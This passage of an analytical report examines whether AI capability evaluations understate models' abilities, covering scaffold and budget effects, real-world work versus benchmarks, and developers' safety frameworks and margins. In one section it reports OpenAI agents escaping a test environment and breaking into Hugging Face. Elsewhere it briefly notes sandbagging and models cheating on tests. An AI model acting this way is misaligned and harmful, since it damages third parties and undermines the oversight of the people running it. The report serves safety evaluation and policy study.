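| GPT-3.5 Turbo | same | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2 | Almost entirely more attempts |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CyberSecEval 2, memory corruption (corrected) | 0.12 | 0.55 | Same study | New agent, more attempts, error detector |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | same | 0.16 | 0.58 | Same study | same |
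| Gemini 1.5 Flash | same | 0.11 | 0.47 | Same study | same |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | same | 0.09 | 0.39 | Same study | same |
| GPT-4o | InterCode-CTF | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | About 1 | New agent, more attempts |
| GPT-4 | InterCode-CTF | 40 of 85 | 53 of 85 | Same study | More attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | 42% | 78% | Under 1 | Claude Code |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Bench Hard | 44% | 62% | Unknown | Claude Code |
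| Claude Sonnet 4 | CORE-Bench Hard | 33% | 47% | Unknown | Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench Hard | 51% | 42% | Unknown | Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR time horizon | About 5 hours | No clear difference | Unknown | Claude Code |
| GPT-5 | METR time horizon | About 2.3 hours | No clear difference | Unknown | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR time horizon | About 5 hours | Barely changed | Unknown | Four times the token budget |
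| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR time horizon, 2025 tasks | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 4 | Testing software |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | same | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 10 | Testing software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | same | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 1 | Testing software |
| o3 | same | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 9 | Testing software |
| GPT-4o | same | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 10 | Testing software |

The following count groups these by cause and size of change. "No clear change" includes differences in METR's horizons that weren't statistically significant.

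| Cause | Rise of 30 points or more | Smaller rise | No clear change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent with more attempts | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More attempts alone, or nearly so | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial scaffold | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Testing software | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Larger token budget | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Thirteen of the 22 scores went up, nine of them by a lot. Seven of those nine come from one project, Naptime, and the other two from InterCode-CTF and CORE-Bench, so the 22 scores are much closer to a handful of independent findings than to 22. Chance could also account for some of the smaller changes on CORE-Bench.

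The large gains all came after a first test that had obviously limited the model. Meta's test allowed no reasoning or tools, the original InterCode agent stopped after ten actions, and CORE-Agent apparently suited Opus 4.5 badly. By contrast, METR's first measurements already used a working agent loop with a fairly large budget, and no later change to the setup produced a clear gain. An evaluator who suspects that a low score understates a model's ability should therefore first check how the agent worked, especially whether it could run its own code and see the result.

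Results differ almost as sharply by release date. Among the 11 comparisons on models released before 2025, eight show a large rise. Among the 11 on models released in 2025, one shows a large rise, two a smaller one, six no clear change and two a fall. Evaluators have certainly improved their agents, but these results don't show that they have fixed the problem. Nearly all the older comparisons are about hacking, while most of the newer ones are about software and research code. In AISI's budget sweeps, the hidden ability was greatest in recent models on cyber tasks, which the newer half of the table hardly covers. The table includes no models released in 2026.

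### Why this isn't a rate

The figure of 13 out of 22 doesn't give the chance that a new model's first score is too low, because these models aren't a random sample. Few models get a second test. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on its old suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Evaluators also have new models to test, and METR says it sometimes skips a release entirely because its capacity is limited.

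People also choose which tests to retry. Greenblatt began his project after a colleague suggested that language models could surely beat the existing record. Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's setup made its tasks unrealistically difficult. All three had good reason to expect a higher score before they started, and people would have put less effort into retrying a test that looked sound.

Publication bias skews the sample further toward large gains. Suppose 100 teams retest a model and 10 of them find a large gain. If nine of those 10 publish, but only 18 of the other 90 do, readers will see 27 results, and a third of them will show a large gain, even though only a tenth of the teams found one. METR published its null results partly because it had a well-known chart to defend, and most people who fail to improve an agent have no such reason to write it up.

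The published record also leaves out some abilities that were missed at release, because the people who find them can have reasons to keep them secret. A criminal who finds a better way to hack with an existing model won't publish the finding, and a company may treat its best scaffold as a trade secret. The number of such cases is unknown, so we can't safely assume that the published record overstates the problem.

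Tuning can also inflate later scores, because a team can keep adjusting its agent until its score on a particular test stops rising. Turtayev and colleagues spent several weeks improving their agent on the same 85 tasks they used for the final score. It would probably have scored lower on new tasks of the same difficulty, though hardly as low as 26 of 85. Greenblatt took more care, working mostly on training puzzles and some separate test puzzles and calculating the 50% on 100 others, but with so few puzzles the standard error was still about five points.

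An agent tuned to a test really does solve more of its tasks, but part of the gain is specific to that test. An attacker with one valuable target can tune an agent in the same way, so the tuned score is the relevant one for some risks. To support a general claim about autonomy, an evaluator would need to freeze the improved agent and try it on tasks that nobody had used to develop it.

### Has anyone withdrawn a safety judgement?

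A higher score changes a safety judgement only if it crosses the threshold at which the developer would have acted differently. Later elicitation does not appear to have led any developer or evaluator to publicly and formally withdraw a finding that a released model lacked a dangerous ability.

Naptime is probably the closest historical case. It undermined the evidence for Meta's conclusion, since GPT-4 Turbo could get a perfect score on a test it had seemed almost unable to do. Yet Glazunov and Brand largely agreed with Meta about the practical risk. They wrote that these tools still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, because real research involves finding where to look in a large system, whereas the test programs always contained a fault.

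The InterCode-CTF result didn't overturn a judgement about a particular model either. Turtayev and colleagues argued that it contradicted earlier research suggesting that frontier models couldn't do cybersecurity. That is a fair criticism of a general claim, but success at high-school challenges doesn't make a model dangerous. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team did reverse its own verdict on CORE-Bench within days. According to its *Insights* page, it released results for Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and declared the benchmark solved on 3 December. But reproducing published research isn't an ability that would require extra safeguards.

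GPT-5 is the most informative recent case because OpenAI made an explicit judgement about it. The *GPT-5 System Card* treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers stronger safeguards, but not in cybersecurity. Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, found it better than earlier models but not a dependable tool for attacks. When de Moor and Ziegler published XBOW's results a few days after release, they said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment and pointed out that OpenAI had described its own scores as probable lower bounds.

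OpenAI later raised its cybersecurity rating twice, but each time for a new model, so neither change implies that GPT-5's rating was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described that model, launched six months after GPT-5, as the company's first to be treated as High in cybersecurity. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first to get the top rating, Critical, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

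The closest thing to a challenge in 2026 is METR's view that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR, an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic over evidence the company already had; it did not use a better scaffold or a larger budget. Anthropic had not based its own conclusion on a failed test alone.

The lack of withdrawals is weak evidence that the original judgements were right. Developers often leave a margin, so a model can do considerably better than its score without crossing a threshold. METR, for example, judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not cross one even under the most generous scoring. Companies also have little reason to re-rate an old model after releasing a stronger one with stricter safeguards, and admitting a mistake could be embarrassing or legally awkward.

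No public test has directly measured whether a better scaffold could have changed GPT-5's rating. XBOW tested GPT-5 in its platform on its own benchmark and on real websites, while OpenAI ran its simulated attacks without XBOW's tools. A direct test would run GPT-5 in XBOW's platform on OpenAI's simulated attacks.

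## Do agents do more outside the tests than their scores predict, or less?

Retesting a model shows whether its first score on a test was right, but to learn whether the test resembles real work, people have to look at jobs that weren't designed as tests. The results from 2026 were mixed. Agents wrote large programs that would have taken people weeks or months, but they failed three-quarters of the complex jobs in one area of OpenAI's own coding.

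### A compiler and a browser

Agents at Anthropic built the C compiler mentioned earlier, and agents at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built the web browser. Cotra concludes from such projects that agents already seemed to have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on software with extremely precise specifications. METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

However, a 12-hour horizon doesn't rule such projects out. At the shallow slope calculated earlier for Opus 4.6, a model with that horizon has about a 17% chance of finishing a task that takes a person a month (160 hours), and about a 10% chance on one that takes three months. With a slope of 1, the chances would be 7% and 2%. If ten companies each tried a three-month project at the shallower slope, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded, and the successful company would be the one to publicise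 its result. The formula is unreliable for tasks so much longer than the longest test tasks. Still, a few publicised successes can't establish that the score was too low unless someone also counts the failures.

People had also done much of the directing before the agents started. The C language has a published standard, and a programmer can test a compiler by compiling existing programs and seeing whether they run correctly. A programmer can likewise check a browser against web standards and rival browsers. Cotra's third example, a version of the game SimCity for a new platform, took four days, and the account she links to says the work was done "without reading the code". Someone working that way has to check the program mainly by running it.

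The work is still hard, but an engineer who writes thorough tests and then leaves the agents alone for a week has already done some of the hardest thinking. To judge the agents' autonomy, we would want to know how often the engineer restarted an agent or changed its instructions, and how many earlier attempts failed.

METR also designs its tasks to be well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so they differ from these projects only in degree. An agent that can run thousands of tests after every change gets far more guidance than one working from written instructions alone.

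Another explanation, from Cotra, is that long projects may be easier to divide than short ones. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to share among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project can usually be divided fairly well, and a project that takes years of work almost always can. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. The horizon METR measured on single tasks would then be a poor guide to the largest project agents could complete.

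She doubts that this fully works, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. For METR's existing tasks, which take up to perhaps 20 hours, a large team would need about as long as one person, but the two times could soon diverge.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

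In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The incident addresses a common and reasonable objection that success in cyber tests such as AISI's, whose simulated networks had no defenders, might not carry over to a company's real systems. Hugging Face was a real organisation, and no evaluator had designed its systems to be solvable.

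The skill involved doesn't clearly contradict the test scores, because AISI has also recorded agents taking over whole simulated networks. It was more surprising that agents sustained a long piece of work outside the area they were supposed to work in. A capability score measures what an agent does when an evaluator gives it a task and a boundary, but not whether it will stay inside that boundary. A company that relied on the score alone could therefore underestimate what its agents might do in practice, even if the score was accurate.

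A single break-in proves that agents could do this once, in those circumstances, but it doesn't give a success rate. It also can't be placed on METR's scale, because nobody has timed a person on the same job.

### How the forecasts turned out

Many people also base predictions on METR's horizons, so later measurements offer another check on how people read the scores. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the year's progress in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He had thought very fast progress might produce an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without "any very large jumps". He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

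In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, which allowed for somewhat faster growth, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite.

| Forecast | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 (170-day doubling, starting from GPT-5) | about 18 hours |
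| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours |

The measurement METR published in November falls between Cotra's two forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. That is about twice what Greenblatt's rate implies, and it matches the top of the range Cotra gave in January, a forecast she was right to call too low.

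Her March figure looks too high so far, but it may not be far off. GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, and one more doubling by the end of December would put the frontier at about 80 hours. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 80 hours from 100. If the human times behind the November figure contain a systematic error as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered, the measured 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92.

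Greenblatt's description of 2025 has held up better than his prediction. Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, when his rate implied about three and a half, so progress in the rest of the year was fast but included no great leap. In February, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, when his rate implied about five. The lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours, so the result was only weak evidence against his prediction when it appeared, but later measurements made the case against it much stronger.

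The faster pace may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration in three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in these areas, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Epoch saw no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test it ran without giving the models external tools. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

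### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR's November update added open-ended tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

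Newsroom America's account of the first result is stronger than Faisal's. It reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, while Faisal writes that no model "cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work, which could be true even if a few designs had some value. The difference matters for whether agents can contribute to this work at all, but the weaker claim is enough to conclude that they can't do it without a researcher.

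The poor designs may be due to a lack of feedback or context. Researchers often learn that an evaluation is bad only after building it and running it on a few models, and a model that only writes a proposal gets no such feedback. METR's staff also know which questions they have already tried and which would affect a decision, and much of that knowledge may never have been written down. A better test would give the same brief to newcomers to the field. If their designs also failed to impress METR, missing context would explain the result better than poor judgement.

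The philosophical task has a different weakness. No program can tell a good argument from a bad one, so people have to set the standard. A model that disagrees with them may be reasoning badly or may just weigh considerations differently. Even so, falling short of the human standard is a relevant failure, because an agent that chooses research directions for a company will have to make judgements its human colleagues can trust.

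The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results on open-ended tasks. METR hadn't claimed that its software horizons would apply to this kind of work. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it doesn't take a 40-hour horizon to mean that an agent can do any 40 hours of office work.

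### Research work at OpenAI and Google

Some of the best evidence on ordinary work comes from AI companies' own staff. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for agents used in its research. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Low spending is unlikely to be the main cause of these failures, since some of OpenAI's top researchers spend $23,000 a day on agents.

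These figures seem to conflict with an earlier announcement from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It described an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works "under human direction", and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This direction could easily account for the difference between days and hours, because a researcher who notices a mistake early can stop the agent from spending more time on it.

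In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the same models' horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. His ratios imply real-work horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

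Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare each company's agents with the strongest model from any developer, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer. The smaller ratios also depend on a conversion, because he infers METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using direct measurements.

#### Two reasons the gap could be smaller

Real workplaces contain impossible tasks, an objection that Naam takes up in his addendum. Evaluators repair or remove a task when they find that no agent could do it, but an employee may ask for something that the available data can't support. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a slope *β* of 0.6, the task length at which it can do that is shorter by a factor of

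$$\left(\frac{16}{4}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 10$$

The same 15% would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.8. A few requests that an agent has no chance of completing can therefore greatly shorten an 80% horizon measured on real work.

The other reason is that METR times people who are new to the task, whereas OpenAI's researchers already know their own systems. If the researchers finish a job three times faster than a newcomer would, the same job counts as three times shorter. Multiplied together, these two effects would account for a 30-fold gap even if the agents were no worse at real work than at METR's tasks. Both the 15% and the factor of three are illustrations, and the true values could be much smaller. But a ratio of 33 doesn't by itself show that agents do much worse outside the test.

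Comparing the 50% horizons avoids much of the first problem. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours. GPT-6 Astra's is about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. If the agents inside OpenAI mostly used a model of similar strength, the gap is still large, at somewhere between 13-fold and 20-fold.

Naam also found that from June to October, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. A fixed share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain this, because it would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. One possible explanation is that researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI says that agents are handling increasingly complex tasks, and two jobs that take a person three hours can differ a lot in difficulty. If the three-hour jobs in October were harder than those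 in June, the figures would understate the improvement.

#### Faster research without longer tasks

In the same month, other forecasters reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Naam's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to calculate how much AI was speeding up progress there. The speed-up matched the level that AI 2027, an earlier scenario of very rapid progress, reaches five months later, which they called very unexpected. All of them now think that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

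Naam finds that AI 2027 overstates the length of task that agents at OpenAI and Google can do by a factor of more than 100. Both claims could be true, because Lifland and colleagues' is about the pace of research in a company full of skilled people, and Naam's is about what an agent finishes alone. Agents that reliably do thousands of short jobs under supervision could speed up research a great deal even if they could still finish only short tasks alone. The two also used data from different companies, and Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's and Google's.

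Smaller organisations can also check performance on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top models on Epoch's own capabilities index, so a high rank there did not guarantee acceptable work.

### When code passes the tests but not the review

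The gap also appears in individual code changes. An agent passes a SWE-bench task if its change makes the software project's tests succeed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the passing changes for poor code quality or for violating the project's conventions.

If that share applied generally, a 70% pass rate would mean that 35% of the changes were good enough to use. The effect on a time horizon would be even larger, because an agent that passed every test would still get only half its work accepted and so would have no clear 50% horizon.

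That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers also reject plenty of code from people. A human contributor normally gets comments and a second chance, and many style problems are easy to fix once somebody points them out. A fair test would show maintainers a mixture of human and AI changes without labels, then let each author revise. Some rejections may also reflect weak elicitation, since an agent can't follow conventions it has no information about. Still, METR found the same tendency in its own work, where agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored their results as a whole instead of using an algorithm.

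Unlike in the philosophical task, the score here directly overstates the ability it is supposed to measure. The agent did the assigned job and its work passed the test, but the intended user wouldn't have accepted that work.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Choosing experiments within a task is a narrower skill than deciding which tasks are worth doing, so it may be too simple to conclude from the evidence so far that agents are good at carrying out work and bad at deciding what to do. An agent that runs an experiment gets a result that can correct a bad hunch, whereas the models that designed evaluations for METR had to work out for themselves what would be useful to know.

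An evaluator could test the narrower skill by giving a model and a group of experts the same research questions and computing budget, and having the same coding agent run everyone's experiments. If the model used no more compute than the experts to find answers, the poor evaluation designs would be weaker evidence of a general lack of research judgement.

### Does ease of checking explain the difference?

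One possible way to reconcile these cases is that test scores understate what agents can do on work that is easy to check and overstate it on everything else. Greenblatt has similarly described the agents' strongest area as software work that is easy to verify and doesn't need many new ideas. METR's view of Claude Mythos 5.2 also fits this explanation. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

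| Work | Could the agent check its progress? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler and browser | Yes, against standards and existing software | Months of human work, with flaws |
| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Yes, by timing the training | Strong performance by Mythos 5.2 |
| Complex inference code at OpenAI | Mostly | 75% failed |
| Code for maintainers | Tests yes, conventions only partly | Half of passing changes rejected |
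| Designing evaluations | Hardly | None useful, according to Newsroom America |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | Worse than people |

Agents can fail at jobs that are easy to check. OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex jobs involving inference code, even though a programmer can measure whether such code runs, how fast it is and whether it gives the right output. They did well at checking training runs, which often means noticing that something looks wrong. The jobs may also have differed in difficulty, and the published percentages can't separate that from how easy they were to check.

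Checking could help agents in two ways. During the work, an agent can find and correct its mistakes. In training, a company can reward a model automatically for right answers and so train it on huge numbers of similar tasks. METR has suggested both as reasons why agents do so well on MirrorCode. If training is the main reason, agents should struggle with an unfamiliar kind of task even when they can test their work at every step, whereas they should do well on it if the main reason is feedback during the work.

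The claim that scores overstate what agents can do also has limits. It holds for code that passes its tests and then fails review, because the score and the real job concern the same change. For evaluation design and philosophy, there was no earlier score that could have been too high, only a guess that success at software would carry over.

The claim that evaluations understate autonomy rests mostly on projects that became famous because they worked. An evaluator could test it by choosing 20 large, precisely specified programs in advance and having agents build them all. Half the agents would get a full set of tests to run as they worked, and the other half would get only the written specification. The overall success rate would show whether the compiler was typical, and the difference between the two groups would show how much the tests contributed to success.

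## How do evaluators and developers allow for understatement?

Evaluators who suspect that a score is too low can improve the test or assume that the model is somewhat more capable than the score suggests. Companies and evaluators now do some of both. Most improvements to the test correct only one cause of understatement.

### Showing the whole curve

The easiest improvement is to publish results at several levels of effort, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. OpenAI showed in its system card for GPT-5.6 how performance changed with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks about a problem. AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and reports, for each budget, how reliably they succeed and how hard a task they can solve.

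A model at its highest reasoning effort can still hit the evaluator's token cap, so a curve that levels off as effort rises doesn't show that a longer run would also fail. All the points on a curve also usually come from the same scaffold, so the whole curve will be too low if that scaffold suits the model badly.

### How many tokens are enough?

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest token budgets at which a failure is good evidence that a model can't do a task. To find them, it checks whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks.

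On a small suite, reach can stop rising by chance. About six of AISI's 70 or so cyber tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens, or 2.6 tasks for each doubling of the budget. If tasks are scattered randomly across that range, there is roughly an 8% chance that a given doubling adds no tasks even though the next one would add some. Waiting for two flat doublings in a row would be safer, but the evaluator would then have to pay for runs up to four times as long as needed.

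Reach can also stop rising because the suite has no harder tasks left or because the scaffold fails to track progress over long runs. Evaluators can't assume last year's token budget is still enough, since newer models often make better use of extra tokens.

To save money, AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs. The simplest method would extend the curve of score against token budget. If a model's score rises by 4 points when the budget doubles from 5 million to 10 million tokens, it should rise by about 12 more over the three doublings to 80 million. This assumes that the curve won't flatten, which is one of the things the evaluator needs to find out. The method also fails on a single long task such as The Last Ones, which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every cheap run would score zero unless the evaluator gave credit for the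 steps completed along the way.

### Refusals and faulty runs

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures once the model is on the market. Testing these versions prevents refusals from hiding an ability, but the model may still give up early, cheat or hold back.

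The access rule exempts models that are no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. That comparison depends partly on quick benchmarks, so a score that is too low because of poor elicitation could exempt a model from the access that would reveal the mistake. To guard against this, the code requires a wide margin for measurement error in the comparison.

Finding and fixing spurious failures is slower, and a release schedule may not leave time for it. In the change log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its 2024 review found some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers. It also found that one round of tests had finished three days late so that staff could improve the elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed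 work.

That was a reasonable decision, but a longer interval gives models more time to improve between tests. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons more than triple in six months.

### Assessing the company instead of the release

Tests tied to releases miss models that a company uses only internally. METR proposes to assess companies' internal use of AI in three parts: what past incidents show about the models' behaviour, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It piloted company-wide assessment with four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and ran a second exercise from August to October.

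Anthropic has adopted a similar schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. The report covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this test. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

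The evidence in these reports can still be seven months out of date, because each may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication and the next may be six months away. Horizons could have grown almost fourfold in that time. The 30-day rule helps only if Anthropic recognises that the new model is riskier, which may depend on the same kinds of test that understate models' abilities.

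### What the companies and the EU require

A safety margin means treating a dangerous threshold as near before tests show that a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest mechanism. For each critical capability level, the company sets a lower "alert threshold", so that an assessment should flag a model before it reaches the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. The company may also test more often if progress is fast enough to use up the buffer between the two levels, but the framework doesn't specify the buffer's size.

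Google DeepMind treats automated AI research as a special case. Attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a model's hacking ability than the company puts into testing it. But the company doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may also use its own rate of progress as evidence. This largely avoids the problem of tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, although the evidence may arrive only after AI has begun to speed up research.

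OpenAI promises to test models at the highest available settings with the best current scaffolds, and to fine-tune them where appropriate, for example if it plans to release the model's weights. It treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says it takes this uncertainty into account, but doesn't say by how much. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI will use elicitation that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound on capabilities. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so this wording may change.

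Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to ensure that tests gave a warning while a dangerous model would still take about six times as much effective training compute. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict such a buffer. Under its current rules, risk reports should include evidence and reasoning, but the rules set no multiple and no minimum standard of elicitation.

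The European Commission's code is the most explicit about what a margin must cover. It lists under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match what the relevant attackers could achieve.

That could be a demanding standard. The code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a serious outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. An evaluator who had to match three months of elicitation by such a group would need about 130 person-weeks. METR's 2025 time-horizon paper reported two or three engineer-weeks for the models that got the most attention.

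| Framework | Elicitation | Margin | When the company reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Best current scaffolds, highest settings, almost no refusals | Allows for uncertainty, size not stated | Before major deployments, and as techniques improve |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | Alert threshold below each critical level, size not stated | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after substantial changes |
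| Anthropic (July 2026) | No minimum in the rules for risk reports | No multiple in the rules for risk reports | Every three to six months, and for some new models |
| European Commission (July 2025) | State-of-the-art, matching relevant attackers | Required, size left to the company | Before release, then kept up to date |

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without following the code. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know whether regulators would accept a vague margin.

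The company frameworks share a weakness with the code's exemption, because a quick test can decide whether anyone runs a thorough one. OpenAI, for example, starts with automated tests. If a model stays below their preset thresholds, the company's safety advisers may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further work. A margin for understatement added only in the deeper assessment would never be applied to that model.

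### A margin in numbers

An evaluator could calculate a margin by multiplying the measured horizon by separate allowances:

$$h_{\text{assumed}} = h_{\text{measured}} \times a_{\text{budget}} \times a_{\text{scaffold}} \times 2^{m/D}$$

Here the two *a* terms are the allowances for a larger token budget and a better scaffold, *m* is the number of months until the next test and *D* is the doubling time in months. Suppose an evaluator starts from AISI's rough estimate that the frontier horizon on cyber tasks was 2 hours, at an 80% success rate and with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The budget allowance of 7 comes from AISI's figures. The scaffold allowance of 1.5 and the four-month doubling time are illustrative.

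| Step | Multiply by | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at 2.5 million tokens | | 2 hours |
| Budget of 50 million tokens | 7 | 14 hours |
| Better scaffold | 1.5 | 21 hours |
| Six months until the next test | 2.8 | about 59 hours |

This may count the same gain twice. Suppose the better scaffold works by halving the tokens that each task needs. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that is like doubling the budget, which would multiply the horizon by nearly 1.6 at the rate of return implied by AISI's figures. But an agent with 50 million tokens may already have enough, so saving tokens would help it little. The budget allowance would then include the scaffold's whole benefit, and the estimate should be about 40 hours. The allowance for time can also overlap with the others, if horizons grew in the past partly because evaluators gave newer models better scaffolds and larger budgets.

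Multiplying can also give too low a figure. Because AISI's trend in cyber horizons is steeper at the larger budget, a four-month doubling time at 2.5 million tokens would become about two and a half months at 50 million. The horizon would then grow by a factor of 5.3 in six months instead of 2.8, reaching 74 hours even with no allowance for the scaffold.

An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a model with the best scaffold and a large budget together. That one measurement would replace the separate allowances for scaffold and budget, so the evaluator would mainly need to allow for the months until the next test.

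### Acting before the tests are finished

OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of a margin in practice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that early results meant it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Although it hadn't finished testing the model, it tightened security, began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra for risky actions and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules.

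On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the company's conclusion, based on further tests, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The precaution had started 25 days before this formal finding. This is a good example of acting on uncertain evidence, but it doesn't show how often such a rule would raise a false alarm. The precaution also began only after Astra had done very well on tests, so it wouldn't have caught a model whose scores badly understated its capabilities.

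### How are inability arguments faring?

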